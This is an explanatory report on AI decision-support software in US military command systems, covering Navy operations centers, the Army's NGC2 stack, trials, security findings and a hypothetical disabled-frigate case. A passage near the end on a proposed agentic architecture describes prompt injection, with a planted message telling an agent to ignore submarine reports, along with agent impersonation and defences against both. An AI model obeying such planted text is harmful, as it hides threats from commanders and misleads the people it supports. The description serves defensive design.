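# AI decision support in military command systems and how commanders use it

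## What is a decision-support layer, and whom does it serve?

A decision-support layer is the software in a military command system that turns reports from radars, satellites, ships and supply depots into assessments, warnings and recommendations for the commander. The commander is the officer who holds legal authority over the assigned forces and answers for their use. A recommendation from the software has no effect until someone with authority adopts it. The rest of the command system consists of people, procedures, networks and other technical layers.

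*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied heavily on decision trees, branching sets of if-then rules. Developers now train much of it on data instead. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, the commander of the US Navy's Naval Information Forces, told a conference that artificial intelligence (AI) in fleet headquarters would anticipate an adversary's actions and recommend "optimal courses of action". A course of action is one complete candidate plan that sets out who does what, where, when and with what support. Vernazza was describing an aim, and *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) reports no test results for such software.

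### What the commander decides and what the staff does first

A fleet commander decides where to send ships, which task gets scarce missiles or fuel, when to move from one phase of an operation to the next, and how much risk to accept. The staff does most of the work leading up to these decisions. The U.S. Navy's *Maritime Operations at the Operational Level of War* (2008) limits a staff officer's authority to advising, planning and coordinating, unless the commander grants more. Decision-support software has a similar role in the headquarters, since it can advise but has no command authority.

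US Navy staffs learn their planning work as six steps, which the U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025) sets out:

1. Mission analysis: the staff collects orders, intelligence and facts about its own forces, lists the tasks, and makes assumptions where it lacks facts it needs.
2. Course of action development: planners propose several plans and check that each would accomplish the mission, is possible with the forces available, is worth its cost, differs from the others and leaves nothing out.
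3. Course of action analysis: planners play each plan against a "red cell", a group of colleagues who think for the enemy. Each turn has an action, an enemy reaction and a counteraction that repairs the weakness the enemy found.
4. Comparison and decision: the staff compares the plans and recommends one, and the commander decides.
5. Directive development: the staff turns the decision into a written plan or order.
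6. Transition: the planners hand the order to the people who will carry it out.

Ranking software most directly affects the fourth step, comparison. The faculty at the U.S. Naval War College call comparison a subjective process and advise staffs to present advantages and disadvantages without numbers. A program that scores each plan departs from that advice, however good the scores are. The commander can accept a plan, accept it with changes, build a new one from parts of several, or reject them all and have the planners start again.

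The staff identifies dangers and offers ways to reduce them, but the decision on how and where to accept risk also belongs to the commander alone. The guide's model is Admiral Nimitz's instruction before the Battle of Midway to avoid exposing the force to a superior enemy without a good prospect of doing the enemy greater damage. A subordinate can apply that instruction in a situation Nimitz did not foresee, which makes it much more useful than "accept medium risk." The commander's intent, a related tool, is a short statement of an operation's purpose, desired end state and limits.

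Decision support does not require a computer. Navy planners draw up a decision support matrix, a table of the decisions the commander will probably face during an operation. For each decision, it lists the event that would force it, where that event would occur, the options and the criteria for choosing among them. When the event occurs, the watch officers already have options to offer the commander. Software can do the same job with more data and compute new options on the spot.

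Officers often describe the whole sequence with the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, a model by Colonel John Boyd of the US Air Force. A commander gathers information, works out what it means, chooses, acts, and then observes the result. A side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has adjusted to the last move. Wood and colleagues place support software in the first three stages, where it sorts raw intelligence and builds a picture for "observe" and "orient", then generates and ranks courses of action for "decide". *AI in Military C2-Systems*, a paper by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, finds Boyd's stages too broad for this purpose. It favours NATO's own cycle of collecting, decision making and effecting, with "connecting" at the centre to link the three. Speed matters in both models, but acting sooner doesn't help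 a staff that has misread the situation.

### A maritime operations center at work

A maritime operations center is the headquarters from which a US fleet commander directs ships, aircraft and other forces. Its people come from the permanent staff directorates, such as intelligence, operations, logistics and communications. Those directorates suit routine fleet management, but their separation makes it harder for specialists to talk to each other as an operation requires. The center therefore uses functional teams, which put people with the same skills in one place, often on an around-the-clock watch. It also brings different specialists together in cross-functional planning teams, working groups and decision boards.

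The functional teams can be small. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Fleet Fire Support Officer*, the core of a fires cell, which plans the use of weapons and other means such as jamming, consists of one lead, two planners and the head of the Tomahawk missile planning cell. Others join as needed.

The center also divides its work by time. Current operations handles "What Is". Its watch officers maintain the common operational picture, the shared display of where friendly, hostile and neutral forces are believed to be. Each detected object has a track, a record of its estimated position, movement and identity. When an event on the commander's list occurs, the watch officers report it at once and offer options. Future operations handles "What If" by preparing for contingencies, and future plans handles "What's Next", the following phase of the campaign.

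Smith (2025), a Navy intelligence officer who stood watch in one of these centers, explains in *MOC Intelligence Professionals Enable Decision Advantage for the High-End Fight* that the staff combines the intelligence and operational pictures. Working groups use this shared picture to analyse courses of action, then bring the commander recommendations on fires, movement, protection and sustainment, which are among the Navy's warfighting functions.

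A combat information center is the compartment aboard a single warship where the watch team follows contacts on radar and sonar and fights the ship under its captain's authority. It works at the tactical level of warfare, which covers battles and engagements. A maritime operations center works mainly at the operational level, where commanders link those engagements to the aims of a campaign. The watch team may have less than a minute to deal with an incoming missile, while the fleet staff may have had days to consider whether the ship should be there.

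### Why navies wanted software help

Air defence created an early demand for decision support. In the late 1950s the United States built SAGE, a computer network to defend North America against air attack. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the computers combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences within range could intercept each target. The operators then gave the order. The Navy began work in 1956 on a smaller version for ships, the Naval Tactical Data System. These systems already had, in simpler form, much of what vendors now present as new.

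At fleet level, the pressure comes from the volume of data and the shortage of time. Sensors now supply more data than a staff can fully process, and van Rijn and colleagues warn that too much can paralyse decision-making. Smith is concerned about likely adversaries, which have invested in surveillance and accurate long-range weapons and intend to cut the links between American headquarters and ships. The center at a fleet headquarters may have to decide quickly, with poor communications, on behalf of ships that cannot see the wider situation. The Navy wants every fleet headquarters to have a certified center by 2027.

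Daily practice lags behind that ambition. In an essay for the Center for International Maritime Security, Halton and Reiffen describe dozens of analysts who spend many hours making and editing PowerPoint slides while critical information sits in separate databases. Every center has found a chief data officer or AI lead among its existing staff, although no official staffing list includes such a post. In November 2022, Carrier Strike Group One went further and formed a data science team from volunteers. Over nearly three years, the team fully or partly automated many routine information tasks. The main gain Halton and Reiffen report is more time for human analysis. They argue for wider adoption but give no measurements. Their account suggests that connecting databases and making fewer slides would bring some of the benefit, even without a more ambitious system.

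### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Decision support advises a person. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the two kinds of weapon differ in who selects the target.

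The same calculation can be used for decision support or in an autonomous weapon. Suppose a ship's computer ranks three incoming missiles by danger and proposes an interceptor for each. If an officer must order the launch, this is decision support. If the computer launches unless the officer objects, the ship has an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A practical test is whether the ship fires when nobody responds to the computer's proposal.

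Armed forces have most readily accepted the second arrangement for missile defence, because a person may react too slowly. In the older text of its directive, the U.S. Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons aboard crewed platforms to defend against sudden or massed attacks, but not to target people. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 text exempts some operator-supervised systems that target equipment from review by senior officials.

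The line also blurs when a person approves a strike but software has chosen the candidates. Wood and colleagues give the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to journalists, ranks individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Lavender counts as decision support because it doesn't fire weapons. Yet its users can hand over to it much of the judgement about who might die, even if they formally make every decision.

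In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In present systems, a human initiates the action. Bloomberg's reporters read the unpublished document, and NDTV carried their story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible, since the doctrine's chapter concerns the future and the official spoke of the present. But the current division of work between humans and AI is a policy, which the department can change.

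### Four techniques under one label

Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate. A patrol aircraft's radar may place a ship two miles from the position given in the ship's own identification broadcast four minutes earlier. Fusion software adjusts both reports to a common time and checks whether they could come from the same ship. If so, it merges them into a single track, giving more weight to the more accurate source. Mistakes in this process can make two ships appear as one on the display, or one ship appear as two.

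Machine-learning programs learn to recognise objects and make predictions from examples. Developers give a program thousands of labelled images, recordings or maintenance records, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels well enough. It can then pick out an aircraft in a new photograph or estimate which pump will fail next. Such programs often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can forecast a missile's path from physics, but it has neither an accurate model for predicting an enemy admiral's next move nor direct observations to learn from. Some of that uncertainty will remain however much data the staff collects.

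Mathematical optimisation needs no training examples. People write down a goal, such as the shortest total delay for three supply ships, and limits, such as a minimum fuel reserve for each ship. A program then searches for the routes and times that best meet the goal within those limits. Its answer is "optimal" only for the goal and limits that people wrote down.

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. It can summarise reports, draft briefings and suggest courses of action. An AI agent uses such a model to choose and run other tools. It might search a database, run an optimisation and then draft an order from the result. CSET warns that language models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it, which may make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. The Pentagon nevertheless announced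 in June 2026 that it was building a network of agents for commanders.

Large products, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, combine several techniques, which the single word "AI" obscures. Wood and colleagues object to the word because a criticism of one system may not apply to another. For example, possible bias about faces is a serious concern for a facial-recognition program, while for a program that transcribes intercepted radio traffic the concern is local dialect. Definitions of AI also differ. Wood and colleagues adopt one that requires a system to learn from data, which would exclude a conventional optimiser, while van Rijn and colleagues include any algorithm that carries out tasks requiring intelligence. A commander who asks whether "the AI" is reliable needs a separate answer for each component, because a high score in recognising ships is not evidence that the software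 can plan a convoy.

### The disabled frigate

An invented case will serve to show these tools at work. The facts, as the fleet commander's staff has them, are these:

- A fire has left a frigate without propulsion. It still has electricity, radar and short-range weapons.
- The frigate is 200 nautical miles from a hostile coast and drifting towards it at two knots. The staff believes that missiles on that coast can reach 120 nautical miles out to sea.
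- Two escorts guard it. Each has 20 air-defence missiles and enough fuel for five days on station.
- Either escort could tow the frigate at about five knots, but could not manoeuvre freely while towing.
- A supply ship is three days away with fuel and the pump that the frigate's engineers need. It is unarmed and sails alone. The engineers expect the repair to take one day after the pump arrives.
- A patrol aircraft reported a possible submarine 60 nautical miles north of the frigate yesterday. Nobody has confirmed it.
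- A convoy elsewhere needs one of the two escorts in four days.

The fleet commander, ashore in a maritime operations center, must decide what the four ships do next.

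## How is a command system layered, and where does the AI sit?

Every fact on the staff's list about the frigate reached the fleet headquarters through sensors, radios, computers and people. Engineers and officers both describe that chain in layers, but they mean different things by the word. An engineer usually means the technical stack, in which programs depend on data, data on computers, and computers on radio links. A specialist in data fusion means the levels of processing that turn a raw signal into a judgement about danger. An officer may mean the echelons of command, from a squad or a single ship up to a corps or a fleet. If a vendor says its AI sits "at the data layer", the buyer knows only where the program runs and still has to ask which question it answers and whose decision it informs.

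### From signal to threat

The standard terms for levels of processing come from a model drawn up in the 1980s by the data fusion panel of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US military research body. Engineers have revised the model several times since. The table applies it to the possible submarine near the disabled frigate, assuming the patrol aircraft heard the submarine through a floating sonar buoy.

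| JDL level | Question | Example | Where the software usually runs | Who uses the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, signal | Is there anything here besides noise? | A faint, regular sound | Aboard the aircraft | Sonar operator |
| 1, object | What is it, where is it and how is it moving? | A possible submarine 60 nautical miles north of the frigate | Aboard the aircraft, then in the shared data layer | Aircraft crew, escorts, fleet watch officers |
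| 2, situation | How do the objects relate to each other? | The submarine may be following the frigate | Applications that read the shared data | Escort captains, fleet staff |
| 3, threat | What could happen next, and at what cost? | An attack on an escort while it tows | Warning and planning applications | Escort captains, fleet commander |

Another level, process refinement, covers managing the sensors. Software at that level might recommend sending the aircraft back to drop more buoys.

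The lower levels have to pass up their uncertainty along with their data. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the sound came from a submarine, a 50% chance that such a submarine is following the frigate, and a 50% chance that it could then attack before the ships leave. The chance of all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. A program that drops the word "possible" and treats the submarine as certain will give the commander a figure of 25%, which is two and a half times what it should be, even though the program's arithmetic is correct.

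The levels of processing don't match the ranks of command. An escort's captain makes a threat assessment within seconds if the sonar operator hears a torpedo, while an analyst at fleet headquarters may spend a day on the original recording. Each echelon also has its own radios, computers and applications, so two headquarters can process the same report separately and reach different answers. Machine learning is best supported at levels 0 and 1, where developers can collect labelled examples of sounds and ships. At higher levels, the questions increasingly concern what an enemy intends, and the CSET researchers' warning about predicting people applies.

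### The Army's four layers

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the best-documented example of a technical stack. It replaces software that grew up one tool at a time. Retired General James Mingus and two serving officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, count seventeen separate battle command systems, which forced soldiers to enter the same data more than once and reconcile the results by hand. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, describes four layers in the replacement. From the bottom up, they are:

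- **Transport:** the radios, satellite links and other connections that move information between users.
- **Infrastructure:** the computers and storage, partly in the cloud and partly on equipment that works without it.
- **Data:** the common source of facts that applications read and to which they publish.
- **Application:** the programs that soldiers and commanders open and work in.

The boundaries between the layers are loose. According to AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*, Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested the system, often calls infrastructure the "integration layer" because the separate data feeds meet there. Mingus and his co-authors place the small devices that will replace soldiers' old radios in infrastructure, while GAO lists radios under transport.

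For fiscal year 2026, the Army requested about $1.74 billion for transport and $1.21 billion for infrastructure, the bottom two layers of the stack. Together they make up 89% of the $3.3 billion that GAO counted. The request for the upper two layers was $140 million for data and $215 million for applications. Analysis and recommendation happen mainly in these upper layers, but they depend on equipment in the lower layers that costs several times as much.

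### A sensor report on its way up

Suppose a drone sees a rocket launcher ahead of an army brigade. The launcher is driving at 40 kilometres an hour.

The report first crosses the transport layer, where AI can help by detecting jamming or suggesting a better route for the message. *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026) reports that Ellis wants tools that inform a commander's choice between low-orbit satellites and 5G on a given day, with the commander accepting the risk. If the message arrives three minutes late, the launcher has moved two kilometres, and the system could direct the guns at its old position even if every program in the layers above works perfectly.

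At the infrastructure layer, a computer in a vehicle stores the image and runs a recognition program on it. Doing this close to the drone saves bandwidth because the vehicle can send headquarters a short description instead of a video. The program may mistake a lorry for a launcher. A clock error is a more ordinary fault but can do as much damage. If the computer's clock is one minute wrong, the recorded position will be about 670 metres from where the launcher was at the stated time.

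Software in the data layer converts the report into the shared format and compares it with other reports. Machine learning can help determine whether a radar track and the drone's image belong to the same vehicle. Because of the faulty clock, the matching program may treat them as separate vehicles, and the common operational picture will then show two launchers. Older systems had a crude protection against this mistake, because two disconnected screens might show different things and prompt somebody to ask why. When all the applications read one store, every screen shows the same two launchers, so a match between screens is no evidence that the second launcher exists.

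In the application layer, a fires program might rank the launcher against other targets, and a language model might summarise the situation for the commander. A poor ranking at first affects only that program's users. But applications also publish to the data layer. If an officer changes "probable launcher" to "confirmed" to get past a required field, the new label can spread to the intelligence and logistics applications as fact. The data layer needs to record who made each entry and on what evidence, so that a later user can find the change.

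### An order on its way down

The commander now approves an artillery strike on the launcher. The application records the decision and prepares the fire order. AI could draft the text or flag a missing field. The data layer passes the order to the applications that artillery, airspace and neighbouring units use, and one of them may warn that a friendly helicopter is in the way. The battery's computer, part of the infrastructure, checks that the sender has the authority to give the order. The transport layer carries the message and returns an acknowledgement.

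Mistakes on this route have more immediate effects. An order may contain coordinates from when it was drafted, although the track has since moved. A cancellation may get lost, so that the battery fires after the commander has changed his or her mind. Expiry times and acknowledgements reduce these risks. These safeguards matter for any approval gate, a point where the workflow stops until an authorised person consents, because the gate protects the commander's decision only if the guns receive the order the commander approved.

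### What the trials showed

Anduril, a defence technology company, led the team that built the prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, and Lockheed Martin led a parallel version for the 25th. In September 2025 soldiers used Anduril's prototype in a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. Anduril, describing its own product, reported 26 live howitzer missions, according to a Reuters story in The Sunday Guardian.

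The Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote a fuller assessment of an exercise in January and February 2026. According to GAO's summary, the testers saw progress in AI applications, exchanged data with partner forces, and found the transport layer resilient and effective, though they noted that they had not stressed it to full capacity. Tests of how the data layer and the cloud interact over broken or weak links and a closer review of vulnerabilities were still to come.

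The May 2026 exercise, Ivy Mass, was larger. Anduril deployed more than 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications under simulated cyber and electromagnetic attack, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026). In the same month, the 25th Infantry Division linked sensors, fires and airspace management from Hawaii, the continental United States and the Philippines. These figures measure scale, not the share of messages that arrived late or recommendations that were wrong.

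In June the Army chose a common data layer baseline on which both divisions would build. Anduril leads the work with its Lattice software. According to the U.S. Army, Palantir's Foundry helps connect field computers to the cloud, and a company called Raft supplies data registries and tools that convert formats. Lockheed Martin still helps equip the 25th Division but no longer leads a competing data layer. A common baseline makes applications easier to add because developers can connect to one set of data, but it also makes the whole force more dependent on that set.

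The prototype's final test came in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. Attendance estimates range from Ellis's 8,900 to about 10,000. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) draws on a reporter's four days there and conversations with dozens of soldiers. Many found the live location tracking and certain AI applications useful. They also described overheated hardware, fairly frequent connection faults and applications that lacked data they needed. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their new tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

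The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) quoted Ellis calling NGC2 "functional but not optimized" and announced that the system was ready to spread to other units. He later told the AFCEA audience that processing time had fallen below four minutes per target and that one command-post leader had seen 60% more fires. The leader did not know why, but Ellis credited better targeting and use of data. That is plausible, but he gave no results from a comparable force using the older systems, and more fires could also reflect a different scenario or a more active enemy. The count also doesn't establish that soldiers picked better targets.

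Higher headquarters will probably get the upper layers first. Joe Welch, who manages the Army's command-and-control purchases, told DefenseScoop that data and applications for higher echelons are easier to provide than radios and small computers for lower units. A corps could therefore have a modern planning application while some units that supply its information still use old equipment. The Army hopes to equip eleven divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found no unit-by-unit schedule beyond 2027 and no cost estimate for the whole effort. In October 2026 the commander of I Corps said that the pace of his rollout depended on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

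### Security of the shared stack

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo about an early version of NGC2. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli found "critical deficiencies" in the system's basic security controls, processes and governance. Chiulli wrote that an adversary might gain lasting access undetected, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". He also objected to a rush to add capabilities without real oversight, according to ExecutiveGov.

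An intruder's access would matter more in a shared stack than in a single-purpose program. An intruder who can read the data layer may learn where friendly units are, and one who can write to it could move a track, hide a shortage or change the evidence behind a recommendation. The commander might then reject or approve a bad plan for reasons unrelated to the quality of the planning software.

Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, according to The Sunday Guardian. The Army said it had mitigated the problems. Welch told Axios that every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and other officials said scanning continues while soldiers use it. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined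 it while investigators checked for an intrusion.

The quarantine is encouraging because it worked on a live system with more than 40 applications. But it was one event, and outsiders can't tell from it how many intrusions the monitors would miss. Quarantine also disrupts operations. If the suspect program coordinates artillery, its users need another way to do that until the investigators finish.

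### The Navy's version

The naval counterpart is the Naval Operational Architecture, which the Navy has been building since October 2020 under a programme called Project Overmatch. The Navy lists its parts as networks, infrastructure, data architectures and analytic tools, which correspond closely to the Army's four layers. NAVWAR's *2025 Year in Review* reports 432 Overmatch installations during 2025. Overmatch sends out updates continuously, as phone makers do. The Navy's *Anticipating the Future Fight* acknowledges that sailors may face a steeper learning curve than with older systems, which took years to arrive but came with thorough training.

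ExecutiveBiz's *Why the Navy Wants AI & Other Advanced Tech in MOCs* (2026) describes the Navy's plan for fleet headquarters, which defines a common set of technology with standardised data, customisable applications and "zero trust" security, which checks each user and request even inside the network. The article also describes SAILS, a project in which developers are to use machine learning to combine data from satellites, ships and aircraft and produce intelligence reports. In JDL terms, SAILS would work mostly on objects and situations.

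At a conference in April 2026, Captain Christi Montgomery, the chief of staff at Naval Information Forces, described a more ambitious use of AI as "the layer of orchestration" for a maritime operations center, according to GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026). An orchestration layer is software that combines the outputs of several functions or AI agents into one recommendation. Montgomery's reason was that a workable decision has to account for logistics, combat operations, weather, fuel and people together.

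The disabled frigate shows why the applications need to be coordinated. It will drift the 80 nautical miles to the edge of the missiles' believed range in 40 hours, but the supply ship needs 72 hours to reach it. A supply application working alone might recommend sending the pump to the frigate's present position, while a protection application might recommend that an escort start towing at once. A tow towards the supply ship would shorten the wait but limit how one escort can manoeuvre, so each recommendation affects the other. Orchestration software would give the tow's course to the supply application, return the new arrival time to the protection application, and repeat until their assumptions agreed. It would also have to report any remaining conflicts, such as the convoy's need for an escort in four days.

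Orchestration could equally hide a conflict. Software that reduces everything to one score may accept slightly more danger to the escort in return for an earlier repair, without anyone having approved that trade-off. The software also inherits faults from each application it uses. A commander should therefore be able to see each application's output as well as the combined score.

Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, who directs warfighting integration for the Navy's senior staff, told the same conference that the centers were already using AI to aggregate data, generate courses of action, and automate exchanges between machines. GovCIO Media gives no accuracy figures for these uses. They need very different safeguards because an analyst can check a summary before anyone relies on it, but an automated exchange may set off other events before anyone has looked at it.

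### Specialised agents and an approval gate

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica, describes an orchestration layer in more detail than the Navy's officials did. In the proposed design, a central coordinating agent receives a request from a commander or staff officer, splits it into smaller tasks and gives them to specialised agents, each with access to only certain data and tools. One agent might compare forces while another looks for gaps in sensor coverage. The system then returns options with evidence that can be traced to its sources.

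Any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems must pass a human approval gate. The agents may suggest countermeasures but may not carry out attacks. Their permissions also vary with the kind of work:

- **Administrative:** agents have the most freedom to query and combine non-sensitive data, but produce only reports and analyses.
- **Strategic:** agents can read consolidated intelligence and prepare scenarios. General officers and the Ministry of Defence decide.
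- **Operational:** agents can correlate information across a theatre and propose courses of action, subject to the operational commander's approval.
- **Tactical:** agents may read a platform's sensors in real time, but can give only alerts and suggestions.

This arrangement ties the software's permissions to the echelons of command, unlike a purely technical stack. It also limits the damage if one agent fails, since a logistics agent with no access to weapons can't pass on a firing command.

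But the gate only stops actions, so a false belief can still reach the commander. Suppose an agent wrongly drops the possible submarine from its summary. The summary changes no operational system, so it needs no approval, yet it may lead the commander to approve a dangerous tow. The evidence trail offers some protection if a staff officer has time to read it.

An enemy could cause such an omission through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent will read. For example, a merchant ship's message might contain a sentence telling the agent to ignore submarine reports. A language model receives both its orders and the material it reads as text, so it may confuse them. If agents exchange messages, an attacker may also impersonate one of them. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on unprotected systems of this kind succeeded up to 100% of the time. They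 recommend isolating outside text from trusted commands, verifying every agent's identity, and logging each instruction.

Agents are also less reliable on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake. Checks partway through can catch an error before later steps build on it, but each check takes somebody's time.

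The Brazilian design is still a concept. Braga and colleagues leave a prototype for future work and propose to test it in a simulated joint exercise, measuring, among other things, the time saved, the quality of the options, the success rate of attacks and how often people override the software. Published results for NGC2 would be easier to judge if the Army reported the same measures.

### What still works when the link drops

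A ship can lose its connection through jamming, equipment failure or the position of a satellite. Its captain may also stop transmitting on purpose, because an enemy can locate a ship by its radio signals. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, an essay for the Center for International Maritime Security, Babick argues that AI aboard a warship must run on the ship's own hardware with no outside dependencies. He prefers modest uses: finding patterns in the ship's maintenance records, summarising its logs, and retrieving emergency instructions when smoke is filling a compartment. All of these can work with data the ship already has.

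The Navy's plans for its headquarters follow similar reasoning. BryerJoyner described a "resilient cloud", in which on-site computers keep processing and storing data until a lost connection returns. Montgomery said the Navy was also exploring portable operations centers, ranging in size from a few cases that fit on an aircraft to seven shipping containers. These measures keep a headquarters working, but they can't give it new reports from a ship it has lost contact with.

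For the frigate and its escorts, a break in the satellite link would divide their tools roughly as follows:

- **Still working:** each ship's own radar, sonar and weapons, short-range communication between the ships if they choose to transmit, and any AI program stored aboard with the data it needs.
- **Working with old data:** the common operational picture beyond the range of their own sensors, the supply ship's expected arrival, and any plan the fleet staff sent before the break.
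- **Unavailable:** programs that run only ashore, new intelligence, and recommendations that depend on the whole fleet's current fuel, missiles and positions.

Old data can look just like current data on a screen. The possible submarine was 60 nautical miles away yesterday. At five knots, it could now be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of that point, a circle of about 45,000 square nautical miles that includes the frigate. A display that still shows a single dot at the original position is misleading. Software aboard can widen the circle without any connection if its designers included the age of each report.

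The same problem exists ashore, where the staff sees the escorts' last reported fuel and missile stocks. If one escort has fired eight of its 20 missiles since the link failed, a fleet-level program will keep recommending plans for a ship with 20. The captain on the scene has better information and must act within the commander's intent.

When the ship and the headquarters reconnect, they have to reconcile the changes each has made to its own copy of the data. Keeping only the newest entry could overwrite a correct sighting with a later guess. Both may also have assigned the same escort, one to the tow and the other to the convoy. Software can find this conflict by comparing times and sources, but an officer with authority over both tasks has to settle it.

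## Why are the tools organised by warfighting function?

US Navy doctrine groups related tasks into seven warfighting functions. Towing a frigate falls under movement and maneuver, and guarding a convoy falls under protection. In a fleet headquarters, different staff handle these two functions, often with different software, so two applications can assign the same escort ship to both tasks.

### The seven functions and the 2027 goal

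Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then the head of the US Navy, made the functions a formal standard in the *Navigation Plan 2024*. By 2027 every fleet headquarters, starting in the Pacific, must have a maritime operations center certified in command and control, information, intelligence, fires, movement and maneuver, protection, and sustainment.

The list of warfighting functions comes from joint doctrine, which applies to all the US services. Joint doctrine had six functions in 2006 and later added a seventh, information. *JP 3-32*, the joint manual for maritime operations, explains what a maritime commander does within each function. Under command and control, for example, the commander assigns tasks, allocates resources and manages risk. The information function includes influencing "human and automated decision making", so one side's decision-support software is a target for the other side's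 information staff.

The Trump administration dismissed Franchetti in February 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU helping Navy get new AI capabilities for maritime operations centers* (2025), but the Navy kept her goal, and Vice Admiral Vernazza restated it for all ten fleet centers a year later. MeriTalk's *Navy targets full certification of fleet MOCs by 2027* (2026) quotes him comparing the assessors to the teams that drill a ship's crew in damage control, but does not include the number of centers that have passed. Vernazza also planned to issue a manual during 2026 to standardise the centers' work, according to GovCIO Media's *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual* (2026). An ExecutiveBiz (2026) promotion for a conference that August still described the manual as forthcoming.

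The Navigation Plan sets no accuracy standard for software, so in principle a center with good staff work could pass even if its programs gave poor recommendations.

### Why software follows the same lines

The tools follow the way staffs were already organised before the software existed. The operations center's boards and cells cut across the permanent directorates, but according to *JP 3-32* the directorates still supply the center's people, expertise and facilities. A commander creates and dissolves cells as needed, and a disaster relief operation probably doesn't need a fires cell. A developer who wants to know what a fires program should do will go to the fires cell, so the finished program will reflect that cell's work.

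The functions also influence staffing. Davis (2025), covering the Sea-Air-Space conference for *Seapower* magazine, reports that Vernazza's command was reviewing how many people each center needs to carry out the seven functions.

Different communities also own the data. When the US Army moved from paper maps to computers, each community built its own system, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built Next-Gen Command and Control* (2025). Intelligence soldiers might receive a drone's video and then have to describe it over the radio to the soldiers directing manoeuvre. The Navy is still introducing tools for single communities. DVIDS's *Ribbon Cutting Ceremony Marks Opening of Aircraft Carrier Readiness Operations Center* describes a centre in Norfolk, Virginia, that combines maintenance, logistics, staffing and training data and uses machine learning to predict problems with aircraft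 carriers. Such a tool can be very useful to the people who run carriers, but the fleet commander can't use it to find out whether an escort's engines will last another week.

Budgets and responsibilities reinforce these divisions. The Navigation Plan names one accountable official for each of its targets. The operations centers are assigned to the deputy chief for information warfare, drones and combat training to the deputy chief for warfighting requirements, and piers and other shore facilities to the deputy chief for installations and logistics. An application that matched drones, ships and repair berths would concern all three offices. A 2012 U.S. Navy order, *OPNAVINST 3500.40A*, gave the information office authority to coordinate resource sponsorship for the operations centers, which suggests that other offices held some of the money. Vernazza's command also has to maintain its older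 systems until replacements arrive.

The functions work at different speeds and need different techniques, which is a better reason for separate tools than habit or money. The decisions in the table draw on *JP 3-32*. The times are rough because they depend on the situation and on whether a ship or the fleet staff makes the decision.

| Function | Typical decision | Data needed | AI that helps | Time available | Typical error |
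|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Which task gets a scarce ship? | Missions, priorities, state of the force | Optimisation; language models that draft orders | Hours to days | The plan serves a priority the commander has since changed |
| Information | What should the force reveal, hide or broadcast? | Own radio emissions, news, enemy reactions | Text classification and summaries | Hours to weeks | Counting messages sent as influence gained |
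| Intelligence | Where should the patrol aircraft search next? | Radar, sonar, satellite images, written reports | Recognition, data fusion | Minutes to days | A guess enters the record as a fact |
| Fires | Which target, and with which weapon? | Tracks, weapon stocks, positions of friends and civilians | Recognition, optimisation | Minutes to hours | Wrong identity or an old position |
| Movement and maneuver | Which route, and how fast? | Charts, weather, fuel, enemy weapon ranges | Route optimisation | Hours to days | A short route through a danger missing from the data |
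| Protection | Which incoming missile first? | Tracks, interceptor stocks, positions of defenders | Prediction from physics, optimisation | Seconds to minutes | A friendly aircraft classed as hostile |
| Sustainment | Who gets the fuel or the spare part? | Stocks, rates of use, repair records, transport | Forecasting, optimisation | Days to weeks | Peacetime use taken as a guide to combat |

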